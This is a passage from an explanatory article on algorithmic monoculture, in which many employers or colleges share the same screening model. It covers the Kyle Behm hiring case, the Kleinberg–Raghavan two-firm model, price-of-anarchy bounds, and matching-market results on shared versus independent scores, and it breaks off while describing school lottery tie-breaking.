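# Outcome homogenization when many firms rely on the same screening model

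## What it means for many firms to share a screening model

Employers, lenders and colleges often receive more applications than their staff can read, so many use a screening model, a statistical or AI model whose scores determine which applicants go forward. Most firms can't build their own, so they buy one from a vendor, a company that supplies many firms at once. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The opposite is polyculture, in which they rely on different models or separate human judgements. The main worry about monoculture is outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were made separately.

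Critics often illustrate the worry with Kyle Behm, an American engineering student whose story the mathematician Cathy O'Neil told in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Behm had taken time off college for treatment of bipolar disorder. In 2012 he applied online for hourly jobs at seven chains: Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreens and Yum Brands. He had done similar work before, and a friend at the local Kroger had offered to vouch for him. All seven turned him down. O'Neil recounts in *The Age of the Algorithm*, an interview on the podcast 99% Invisible, that Behm learned from the friend that he had failed Kroger's personality test. When his father, a lawyer, asked about the questions, Behm said some resembled the mental health assessment he had taken in hospital. His father filed complaints against all seven companies with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission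 (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

Lauren Weber and Elizabeth Dwoskin's Wall Street Journal article *Are workplace personality tests fair?* traces only two of the seven firms' tests, Kroger's and PetSmart's, to a common source, the vendor Unicru, which the software company Kronos bought in 2006. The other five firms may have used other products, though these could still have had much in common, since job-screening personality tests largely rest on one psychological model from the 1930s. So the case probably shows two firms with the same vendor and five with similar tests, which is a weaker form of sharing than the usual telling implies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), for example, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell the story with one hiring algorithm behind all seven rejections.

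### From application to score to rejection

A screening model turns what an applicant supplies (a résumé, test answers, a recorded interview) into a number. The vendor pymetrics, whose records of some four million applications are the largest field evidence on the subject, used online games. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the client firm picked at least 50 of its current employees in a role, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how they played from how random people in its database played. The model then scored each applicant's play between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and a score below it meant "do not recommend". Some clients preferred results in three colours or five tiers. Behm's result at Kroger was a "red", and according to Weber and Dwoskin, red applicants rarely get an interview.

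Firms that share a screening model can set different cutoffs for rejecting applicants. If one firm passes everyone who scores above 0.5 and another passes everyone above 0.6, an applicant who scores 0.55 passes at the first and fails at the second. But anyone who scores below the lowest cutoff fails at every firm. Other products rank applicants, and the recruiter decides how far down the list to read. In a press release, the vendor Hirevue (2026) describes one such product, an automated voice interviewer that can score spoken answers and rank candidates for review.

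### Degrees of sharing

In the strictest case, two firms use the same model, so an application gets the same score at both. If the firms also use the same cutoff, they make the same decision. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers. However, few applicants in those records applied to two employers that used the same model, so sharing identical models explains little of what those applicants experienced.

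More often, one vendor supplies different models to different clients. Pymetrics fitted a model to each client's own staff, but twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the company stored an applicant's gameplay data and reused it for any further application within 330 days. If an applicant played badly once, every pymetrics employer they applied to in that period received an assessment based on that session. How much the models differ then depends on how differently they weigh the same gameplay data.

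Models built separately by competing vendors can also share components, meaning training data, base models or methods. The original definition of algorithmic monoculture covered only reliance on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened it to include systems that are merely built in similar ways, and proposed that shared components by themselves make outcomes more alike. Their example is the software that US colleges use to manage enrolment. An earlier analyst had counted between five and ten prominent vendors of it, with markedly similar methods. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on both papers, calls sharing components the weaker but more typical form of monoculture in an interview for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026).

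The wider definition, which includes similar algorithms as well as identical ones, is harder to apply. One can check whether two firms use the same algorithm, but similarity comes in degrees, and almost any two hiring tools have something in common. Somebody has to measure outcomes to determine whether a given overlap matters.

### How concentrated the hiring market is

Most published figures come from companies with something to sell, and they count different things.

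Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 paper. Smith attributes a similar figure to the World Economic Forum. The 90% figure covers automated screening in general, including simple filters such as a required degree or three years of experience, so it doesn't show how many firms use the same model.

Papers on monoculture most readily quote Hirevue's customer figures to show the reach of a single vendor. In 2021 the company reported 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue. By May 2023 the share was over 60%. Hirevue's June 2026 press release repeats "over 60%" and gives a total of more than 1,150 customers, but its customer page in September 2026 listed 40% and "1,000+". The company does not explain the difference. Hirevue also sells video interviews, scheduling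 and chat tools, so some customers may not use its models to score applicants.

Concentration is clearest in applicant tracking systems, the software firms use to collect and manage applications. Jobscan, which sells résumé tools to job seekers, inspected the career pages of the Fortune 500 in June 2026 and detected such a system at 97.4% of them (*Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report*, 2026). Workday alone had over 40%, and Workday and SuccessFactors together had 52.4%. In 2019, Ongig, which sells software for job descriptions, put Workday at 22.6%, almost level with its rival Taleo. The market is much more spread out beyond the largest companies. Among 13,130 firms in Jobscan's scan records, which go back to 2016, Greenhouse led with 19.0%, followed by Workday with 17.5%.

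Employers can use the same tracking software without sharing a screening model. When applicants sued Workday for age discrimination, the company argued that employers decide for themselves whether to switch on its AI features, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Workday also argued that a tool's effects could vary between employers, for instance if the tool trains on each employer's workforce. According to a Workday court filing cited in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue, but the figure doesn't show how many of those rejections followed a model's score.

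As for the companies that make the models, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found 45 vendors with screening products in a list of 300 well-funded recruiting start-ups. Only 18 of them clearly offered assessments built on predictive technology. That is more than a handful, but the count doesn't show how customers are divided among the vendors. It seems safe to conclude from these figures that large US employers use a few suppliers of hiring software. It is much less certain how often the same model screens an applicant more than once.

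### Ten firms that each reject half

Suppose ten firms screen the same applicants and each rejects half of them. If the firms decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model with the same cutoff, they reject the same people, so half of the applicants are rejected everywhere. Each firm is equally strict in both cases, and the average applicant still passes five screens, but under the shared model each person passes either all ten or none.

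Partial sharing falls in between. If five unrelated models each serve two firms, the share of applicants rejected everywhere is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If two unrelated models each serve five firms, it is 25%. Most of the increase in this arithmetic comes as the last few models are merged into one.

Systemic rejection means being turned down at the screening stage by every firm one applied to. The independence baseline is the rate of systemic rejection to expect if each firm kept its rejection rate but decided independently of the others. It is the product of the firms' rejection rates, so for three firms that each reject 10% of applicants, it is 0.1%. It is also how often three randomly chosen people, each applying to a different one of those firms, would all be rejected. Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper divides the observed rate of systemic rejection by this baseline, so a ratio of 1 means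 no homogenization beyond chance. If ten firms use the same model and reject the same half of applicants, the ratio is 512.

### Why an excess does not prove a shared mistake

A ratio above 1 can occur without a shared model or a shared mistake, because applicants differ and firms that judge separately can notice the same differences. Suppose ten firms screen applicants separately, and half the applicants pass each screen with probability 0.8 while the other half pass with probability 0.2. Each firm still rejects half of all applicants. All ten firms reject about one in ten million of the stronger applicants (0.2^10) and 10.7% of the weaker ones (0.8^10). The overall rate of systemic rejection is therefore about 5.4%, some 55 times the baseline.

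Some people are also rightly rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Human hiring managers also agreed with one another long before algorithms, partly because companies wanted similar people and partly because managers had the same prejudices. Prejudice matters here because the example behind the 5.4% figure doesn't specify why the weaker group passes less often. The cause could equally be lack of skill or a surname that most recruiters dislike, and the figure would be the same. Separating shared recognition of merit from shared error requires knowing who could have done the job.

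Suppose the stronger half of applicants are exactly the qualified ones. Each screen then wrongly rejects a fifth of the qualified and wrongly accepts a fifth of the unqualified. If the ten firms judge separately, almost every qualified applicant passes at least one screen, but so do 89% of the unqualified. If all ten firms instead use one model of the same accuracy, a fifth of the qualified, or a tenth of all applicants, are rejected everywhere. The model is no less accurate than the separate judgements it replaced, but its mistakes fall on the same people at every firm, whereas the mistakes of separate screens mostly fall on different people. The shared model also keeps 80% of the unqualified out of every firm, which a defender of sharing may fairly count as a gain.

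Whether models appear to agree more than expected can depend on the choice of baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Earlier work had found that the models agreed far more often than their overall accuracy would predict. Jo and colleagues used a baseline that also accounted for some questions being harder than others. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

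That does not show that the models err independently, because the difficulty of a question has to be inferred from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have much of their design and training in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared because any question those models all missed counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. In hiring, "difficulty" would be how hard an applicant is to place, so if the screening models were nearly identical, the people they wrongly rejected would look like weak candidates.

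### Being screened out and ending without a job

Systemic rejection is also different from systemic exclusion, which means ending with no job, loan or place, though some papers use "systemic exclusion" for what happens at the screening stage. If 1,000 people apply to ten firms with one vacancy each, and each firm independently screens out half of them, about one applicant never reaches a human recruiter. If the firms share a model, 500 never do. In both cases, ten people find work and 990 do not, as long as the firms fill their vacancies.

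Hedden and Raghavan defend shared models largely by arguing that rejection by one firm does not carry over to the next, because each hire changes the pool. If firms all rank applicants identically and hire one after another, the first takes the top candidate, and the runner-up, whom it rejected, is now first in line at the second. Rejection seems to carry over only if each firm is assumed to hire everyone above a fixed cutoff. On that assumption, separate models do leave fewer people without work, but only because the assumption adds jobs.

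A lender that approves everyone above a certain score comes close to using a fixed cutoff, while an employer with one vacancy does not. The arithmetic of the ten firms therefore applies directly to the lender, but only to the screening stage for the employer. Creel and the two defenders disagree about whether a person is wronged when no human ever reads their application, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

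Hedden and Raghavan allow for one exception to the fixed number of hires. Firms that all see the same ranking may pursue the same few candidates, and some searches may then fail. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies how rival firms choose whom to interview when they all see the same score for each applicant, in this case the probability that the applicant will pass an interview.

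## The Kleinberg–Raghavan model of two firms and one vendor

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, let firms choose whether to share a score, a choice firms don't have in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. They showed that sharing can lower the quality of hiring even in normal times, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything the firms had before. The usual worry about monoculture assumes instead that a better algorithm improves decisions in normal times, but that everyone fails together when something unexpected happens.

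### The set-up

Each candidate has a value, the same for every employer, so there is one true ranking, but no firm can see it. Two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, such as a recruiter, or buy a ranking from the only vendor in the market. Both methods produce rankings with random errors, and rankings closer to the true one are more likely. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than a firm's own evaluator.

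The firms' own evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. If both firms buy from the vendor, however, they receive the same ranking with the same mistakes.

The two firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available. Candidates accept any offer. There is no screening stage, so the firms hire directly from their rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan define social welfare as the combined value of the two people hired.

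The example below uses a standard way of modelling noisy rankings, the Mallows distribution. To find how likely a ranking is, count the pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each such pair multiplies the ranking's probability by a factor q, which lies between 0 and 1. A smaller q means a more accurate method: as q approaches 0 the true ranking becomes certain, and at q = 1 every ranking is equally likely. (Kleinberg and Raghavan write φ for 1/q.)

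Three candidates whose true order is A, B, C can be ranked in six ways. The true ranking has weight 1. The two rankings with one pair wrong each have weight q, the two with two pairs wrong each have weight q², and the full reversal has weight q³. At q = 0.50 the weights add up to 2.625, so the true ranking comes up 38.1% of the time and the full reversal 4.8%.

### An example with three candidates

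Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The private evaluators have q = 0.50 and the shared algorithm has q = 0.46. The algorithm is slightly better, and ranks A first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private evaluator.

If neither firm adopts the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets A with probability 57.1%, B with 28.6% and C with 14.3%. Its hire is worth 1.429 on average. The other firm chooses between the two candidates who remain:

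- If A has gone, its evaluator prefers B to C two times out of three, so the hire is worth 0.667.
- If B has gone, it prefers A to C 76.2% of the time, so the hire is worth 1.524.
- If C has gone, it prefers A to B two times out of three, so the hire is worth 1.667.

These average 1.054 when weighted by how often each candidate is hired first. Each firm is equally likely to hire first or second, so each can expect about 1.241.

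If both firms adopt the algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises to 1.472. The other firm then gets the runner-up on the same ranking, who is worth 1 on average, no better than a candidate picked at random, because a Mallows ranking of three puts A and C in second place equally often for any value of q. Each firm can now expect 1.236.

If only one firm adopts, its hire is worth 1.472 when it goes first and 1.082 when it goes second, an average of 1.277. Its rival's hire is worth 1.429 when the rival goes first and 1.029 when the rival goes second, an average of 1.229.

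| Expected value of a firm's hire | Rival keeps its own evaluator | Rival adopts the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm adopts the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better by adopting, whatever its rival does. It gets 1.277 instead of 1.241 if the rival doesn't adopt, and 1.236 instead of 1.229 if the rival does. So both firms adopt and get 1.236 each, although each would have gotten 1.241 if neither had adopted.

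Compared with using two private evaluators, sharing an algorithm raises the value of the first hire by 0.043 and lowers the value of the second by 0.054. About 0.025 of that drop occurs because the algorithm is more accurate, so the first firm hires A more often and A is less often available to the second. The other 0.029 comes from using the same ranking twice, which does harm only when the first firm hires B. A shared ranking that puts B first has already misplaced A, and it ranks A above C only 68.5% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an independent ranking by a private evaluator. When the first firm hires A or C, the shared algorithm orders the remaining two candidates slightly better than a private evaluator does.

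One candidate always ends up without a job, but sharing slightly changes who that is likely to be. The best candidate gets neither job 12.7% of the time when both firms share, and 11.6% when neither does.

### The theorem and its conditions

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the private evaluators are. There is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other does, even though total welfare would be higher if neither adopted it. The proof requires some mild assumptions about noise, chiefly that probabilities change smoothly with accuracy and that greater accuracy gives a better first choice. It also requires two stronger conditions.

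One condition is a "preference for the first position". When two independent rankings of equal accuracy have different top candidates, a ranking's top candidate must still be worth more on average than its second. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this is equivalent to the firm hiring second doing better with a fresh ranking than with the one its rival has just used. They compare it to a committee with two posts to fill. Under this condition, after hiring its top candidate, the committee should meet again the next day and rank everyone afresh rather than take the runner-up.

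The other is a "preference for weaker competition," meaning that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a private evaluator. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers to keep its own evaluator, because an independent ranking is worth more when the firm hires second. But the firm would adopt a nearly perfect algorithm, so at some accuracy in between it must be indifferent. At that accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm gets the same payoff from adopting it as from keeping its own evaluator. By the condition on weaker competition, both firms would get more than this if they both used private evaluators. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, yet both are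 still worse off than if neither did.

In the example, the point of indifference is at about q = 0.468. Between about q = 0.450 and that point, both firms adopt the algorithm and both are worse off than with private evaluators. If the algorithm is less accurate than in this range but still better than a private evaluator, one firm can adopt it while the other has no reason to follow. If it is more accurate, sharing it beats using two private evaluators; at q = 0.30, each firm gets 1.327. A private evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the harm occurs only if the algorithm does so between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The theorem guarantees that such a window exists but does not give its width.

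The Mallows distribution always meets both conditions. Another common way to model rankings is to add random noise to each candidate's value and rank candidates by the results. With three candidates, Gaussian and Laplace noise also meet both conditions. But Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with 15 candidates and Laplace noise in which the firm hiring second does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

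In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The model builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next draw from the old ranking has the same odds as the first draw from a new ranking of the remaining candidates, so the second firm can expect to do equally well with either. Whether sharing does harm therefore depends on the kind of mistakes evaluators make, and the 2021 paper has no hiring data to show which kind they make.

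The effect can occur with more than two firms. In a computed case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 by sharing the algorithm and would get about 0.552 with private evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan also tried five firms hiring in a fixed order. Only the first firm used the algorithm when it was slightly better than the private evaluators, and all five used it when it was much better. In between, the pattern was irregular, and a firm might use the algorithm even though the firm before it had not.

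### The prisoner's dilemma and Braess's paradox

The table above has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of a player's four payoffs, which from highest to lowest come from defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. If adopting the algorithm counts as defecting, the payoffs in the example have the same order: 1.277, 1.241, 1.236 and 1.229.

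Both firms would do better by taking turns using the algorithm than by both avoiding it, whereas in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, which the encyclopedia calls a pure dilemma, no arrangement gives both players more than mutual cooperation does. The two hires are together worth 2.505 if exactly one firm adopts, 2.483 if neither does and 2.472 if both do, so firms that took turns would average 1.253 each. The first adoption adds 0.022 to the total and the second subtracts 0.034. This matters for policy because banning the algorithm would prevent the loss from the second adoption but also give up the gain from the first.

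Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer because each driver picks the fastest route for themselves and the resulting traffic slows everyone down. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the paradox in a 1968 paper, which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In a short note, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. In the hiring model, the algorithm corresponds to the new road. Before it existed, both firms got 1.241 and had no algorithm to switch to. The mechanism is different because drivers lose time to congestion, while the firms lose the benefit of a second opinion.

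### How large the loss can be

In the example, sharing lowers the value of each firm's hire by about 0.5%. That figure depends on where the scale starts, since even a random hire is worth 1. The loss is 2.3% of the value that evaluation adds over random hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a case with three candidates and Gaussian noise in which the loss is about 4%, on a scale where a random hire is worth nothing. They point out that such a loss could be hard to notice because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

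Much worse cases are possible if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it brings in. Kleinberg and Raghavan can then construct examples in which the best achievable total is positive but the total under sharing is negative. The Mallows distribution also allows very large losses in absolute terms, because it does not depend on the size of the gaps between candidates. An evaluator is as likely to confuse two neighbours in the true ranking when one is far better as when they are nearly equal. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore advise caution with the result.

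Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper), Erald Sinanaj and Éva Tardos proved in 2025 that if no hire has negative value, the best possible total is at most twice the total the firms reach when each chooses for itself. Economists and computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. Hedden and Raghavan use the result in their defence of shared models. The 2025 model allows any number of firms, hiring one at a time in random order, and each can choose from a menu of private and shared rankings. It assumes that every ranking on the menu favours better candidates, meaning that, with everyone else's position fixed, the better of any two candidates is at least as likely as the other to take the higher of the two remaining places. The Mallows distribution meets this requirement, as do Gaussian and Laplace noise.

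The factor of two comes from imagining that each firm in an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching methods, switches in turn to the method it would use in the best arrangement. If the candidate it would have hired in that arrangement is still available, the firm does at least as well on average. Otherwise, another firm has already hired that candidate, whose value is therefore part of the equilibrium total. Because no firm gains by switching, the value the firms could capture this way can't exceed the equilibrium total. The value of the candidates already hired can't exceed it either, so the best total is at most twice the equilibrium total.

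No smaller bound would hold for every case. In the example that proves this, two candidates are valuable and a very large number of others are worthless. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another reliably places both valuable candidates near the top, in random order. Every firm chooses the first ranking because a firm that gets to hire first will then get the best candidate, and the other valuable candidate almost always goes unhired. As the number of firms grows, the total value of the hires approaches half of what it could have been. But the firms would also share a ranking in the better outcome, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong shared ranking, and two private evaluators would not have prevented it.

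The bound also weakens if rankings are biased. If bias can make the right order of two candidates only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises from 2 to about 2.56. With no restriction on the rankings, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that when firms are free to choose, the option of sharing can do only modest harm, because a firm that finds independent information gains an edge over its rivals. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this is partly his reading of his own result. A factor of two is not modest, since it would allow half the value to disappear. The small losses in the worked cases support their view better; in the three-candidate example, the ratio is only 1.014. Their point about the market is weaker inside the harmful window. Competition limits the damage there, but neither firm has a reason to go back to its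 own evaluator, because it would get 1.229 instead of 1.236.

### What the model leaves out

The assumption that most favours private evaluators is that they err independently, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible. They cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a foreign accent, and managers at different firms will often make the same mistake about the same person. Even modest correlation reverses the result of the example. If the two private evaluators produce identical rankings about 21% of the time and are otherwise independent, sharing the algorithm is as good as keeping them, and if they coincide more often, sharing is better.

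The model also treats both methods as free. Recruiters' time costs money, and if the algorithm saved each firm more than about 0.006 per hire, or 0.6% of the difference in value between one candidate and the next, the firms would be better off sharing it. The model also doesn't let a firm combine the algorithm with its own evaluator, as it could with a pooled score.

The firms in the model do not compete on wages, and social welfare includes only the employers' gains. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that when firms share a ranking, the top candidates may receive several offers at once and use them to bargain for higher pay. Employers would pay for that gain, so it would count as a loss under the 2021 measure. They add that most recent research on bargaining with multiple offers concerns people who already have jobs, so it is unclear how much unemployed applicants would benefit.

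The firms in the Kleinberg–Raghavan model hire one after the other, so they never waste effort on the same person. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* focuses on that problem. Its firms all interview at once, and each can interview only a limited number of applicants. Suppose two firms have one interview each, one applicant has a 90% chance of passing and another has 60%, and an applicant who passes at one firm would pass at both. If both firms interview the stronger applicant, each has a 45% chance of making a hire, because only one of them can hire that person. Either firm would have a 60% chance if it interviewed the weaker applicant instead.

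When interview slots are scarce, firms that spread out in this way fill almost as many posts as a central planner could. With many firms, that is far more than they would fill if they all interviewed the top scorers. But each firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing the same person. Learning this from its own hiring records could take hundreds of observations, so the platform would have to supply the information. Every firm in that model shares the score, so the result shows how firms can fill more posts under monoculture, but not whether separate models would be better.

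Applicants in the 2021 model have no preferences and never turn down an offer. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) instead covers large markets in which applicants choose among employers.

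## Many employers or colleges and who is left without a place

In the large markets modeled in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, the same number of people end up without a place whether or not firms share a score. Sharing a score affects who those people are and how many of the others get their first-choice firm.

Every applicant has a true value v, and every firm prefers applicants with higher values. Firms can't see v, only a score v + X, where X is random noise. Under monoculture, each applicant has a single X, so all firms see the same score. Under polyculture, each of the m firms sees a score with its own independent X. The firms are equally large and, because applicants' preferences are random, equally popular. Together they have places for a share S < 1 of the applicants, and every applicant prefers any place to none. The same set-up describes colleges and students.

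Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, which means that no applicant and firm would both gain by dropping what they have for each other. In a market this large, a stable matching works through cutoffs. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above its cutoff, each applicant accepts the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle where the acceptances exactly fill the places. Since the firms are alike, they all end up with the same cutoff, P. An applicant gets a place if at least one score exceeds it:

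- under monoculture, if v + X > P_mono;
- under polyculture, if v + max(X_1, …, X_m) > P_poly.

Whether firms share one score or score applicants independently, a share S of applicants get a place and 1 − S do not. Firms that kept their old cutoff when they began to share a score would have empty places, so they lower it until the places fill. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025) prove in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* that the number without a place is the same at every degree of correlation between these two cases. Hedden and Raghavan partly base their moral defence of shared models on this result.

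The result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that every place is filled. Whether it holds in a real market depends on whether places there go unfilled, and whether sharing a screening model affects how many do.

### How the cutoff rises with the number of scores

Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and there are places for half of all applicants. At any firm, a weak applicant's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a strong applicant's anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2.

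If all firms share one score, the cutoff is 0.6, and 60% of the strong and 40% of the weak get in, which fills the places. If two firms scored everyone separately and kept that cutoff, 84% of the strong and 64% of the weak would pass at least one of them, far more than there are places for. The cutoff, P, therefore has to rise until half of all applicants fail at both firms. A weak applicant fails at both with probability P² and a strong one with probability (P − 0.2)², so P² + (P − 0.2)² must equal 1, which gives P = 0.8.

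| | Cutoff | Strong applicants with a place | Weak applicants with a place | Placed applicants who get their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared score | 0.60 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 firms, separate scores | 0.80 | 64% | 36% | 60% |
| 5 firms, separate scores | 0.95 | 77% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 firms, separate scores | 0.99 | 90% | 10% | 22% |
| 25 firms, separate scores | 1.00 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 20% |

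With 25 firms, the market sorts applicants almost perfectly, even though each firm's score is as noisy as before and the firms share no information. This is because the outcome depends on each applicant's best score. No weak applicant can score above 1, but a strong applicant has a 20% chance of doing so at each firm, so almost all strong applicants do so at least once across 25 firms.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* proves the general version. When firms evaluate applicants separately, as the number of firms grows, everyone whose value is high enough to deserve a place gets one, and nobody else does. Under monoculture, adding firms has no effect, because one score still decides everything. So with enough firms, separate evaluators select better applicants than a shared model, even one much more accurate than any of them. In the example, halving the range of the shared score's errors would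 give places to 70% of the strong applicants, but five separate scores with the full range of errors do better. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a small effect of the same kind with two firms.

As in the two-firm model, this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose every evaluator overrates the same people, so that an applicant's score is v + Z + X_f, where Z is an error all firms share. The theorem then applies with v + Z in place of v. Many separate firms would sort applicants perfectly by v + Z, and the shared error would remain in full, just as it would if the firms had all bought their model from one vendor.

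### When separate judgements amount to a lottery

The theorem also requires "light-tailed" noise, which roughly means that very large errors become rare faster than in an exponential distribution. Uniform and Gaussian noise both qualify. With such noise, the highest of many errors is nearly the same for every applicant. For example, the highest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1) and varies less as n grows. Applicants' best scores then differ mainly because their values differ.

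*Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the opposite happens when the noise is "long-tailed", meaning that, for any fixed d, the probability that an error exceeds x + d, given that it exceeds x, approaches 1 as x grows. An applicant who is better by d then has almost no advantage at a very high cutoff, because anyone who clears it does so through a very large error. With many firms the cutoff is very high, so every applicant's chance of a place approaches S, whatever their value.

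For example, suppose the noise exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x, and strong applicants start 1.5 points ahead of weak ones. With one shared score, the cutoff is 3, and 67% of strong applicants and 33% of weak ones get places. With two separate scores, the cutoff is about 4.3 and the shares are 59% and 41%. With ten, it is about 15.7 and the shares are 52% and 48%. Here the shared score selects better applicants than separate scores do, and the gap widens as the number of firms grows.

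Exponential noise lies between the two cases. When Peng and Garg simulated it, strong and weak applicants' chances hardly changed as the number of colleges grew.

The 2024 results hold for any student preferences, and for colleges of unequal size as long as none is disproportionately large. Unequal colleges have unequal cutoffs, which makes the light-tailed case harder to prove. Peng and Garg look for a large cluster of colleges with nearly the same cutoff. If few colleges have lower cutoffs than the cluster, the cluster effectively decides who gets in, much as in the simple case. If many colleges have lower cutoffs, those cutoffs must be widely spread, and anyone with a realistic chance at the more selective of these colleges is almost certain to get into the least selective. The results also extend to a large group of colleges that agree on what makes a good student when the rest of the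 market doesn't.

Neither paper measures which kind of noise real evaluators have. To find out, one would need to know how often an evaluator ranks a weak applicant at the very top. A score range of 0 to 1, which pymetrics used, doesn't show this, because a vendor can squeeze any scores into that range without changing the order of the applicants. If evaluators make this mistake more than very rarely, a market with many separate evaluators could do worse than the light-tailed theorem suggests.

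### First choices and extra applications

Under monoculture, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a place gets their first choice. Under polyculture, a successful applicant may have only one or two offers, and their favourite may not be among them. In the table, the share of placed applicants who get their first choice falls to 22% with ten separate firms.

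Strong applicants face a trade-off. With ten firms, polyculture raises their chance of getting a place at any firm from 60% to 90% but cuts their chance of getting their first choice from 60% to 21%. A strong applicant who mainly wants to avoid unemployment would probably choose polyculture, and one who cares only about a single firm would choose the shared score. Weak applicants don't face this trade-off, because the shared score gives them a better chance of both.

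Extra applications help only under polyculture, where one strong applicant in the ten-firm market has a 21% chance of a place after applying to one firm, 69% after applying to five and 90% after applying to all ten. Under the shared score, the chance is 60% however many firms they apply to, because each application produces the same score. This matters for fairness because applying costs money. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* cites fees of up to $100 per US college in 2022–23. It also cites figures from the Common App, a shared application service, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Colleges lose too, since polyculture can favour a persistent applicant over a better one who applied to fewer places.

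Both results assume that all firms have the same cutoff. If one employer is more popular, its cutoff will be higher, and an applicant who misses it may still meet the cutoff at a less popular firm that uses the same score. Peng and Garg tested this by simulating 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 places each, and making applicants' preferences increasingly similar. As preferences became more alike, fewer applicants got their first choice under either system. But placed applicants still did better on average under monoculture, and extra applications still helped more under polyculture.

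### One lottery or many in school admissions

School admissions offer a real counterpart. Many cities assign pupils to schools centrally, and large groups often have equal priority at a school with too few seats, so the city breaks ties by lottery. It can give each pupil one number for all schools, which corresponds to monoculture, or let each school draw its own numbers, which corresponds to polyculture. A lottery number contains no information about the pupil, so comparing the two systems shows only what happens to applicants, not how well schools select.

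The usual procedure, called deferred acceptance, starts with each pupil applying to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the best priority, using lottery numbers to break ties, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Each school then compares its new applicants with the pupils it has kept, and may reject some pupils it had kept earlier. This continues until there are no more rejections.

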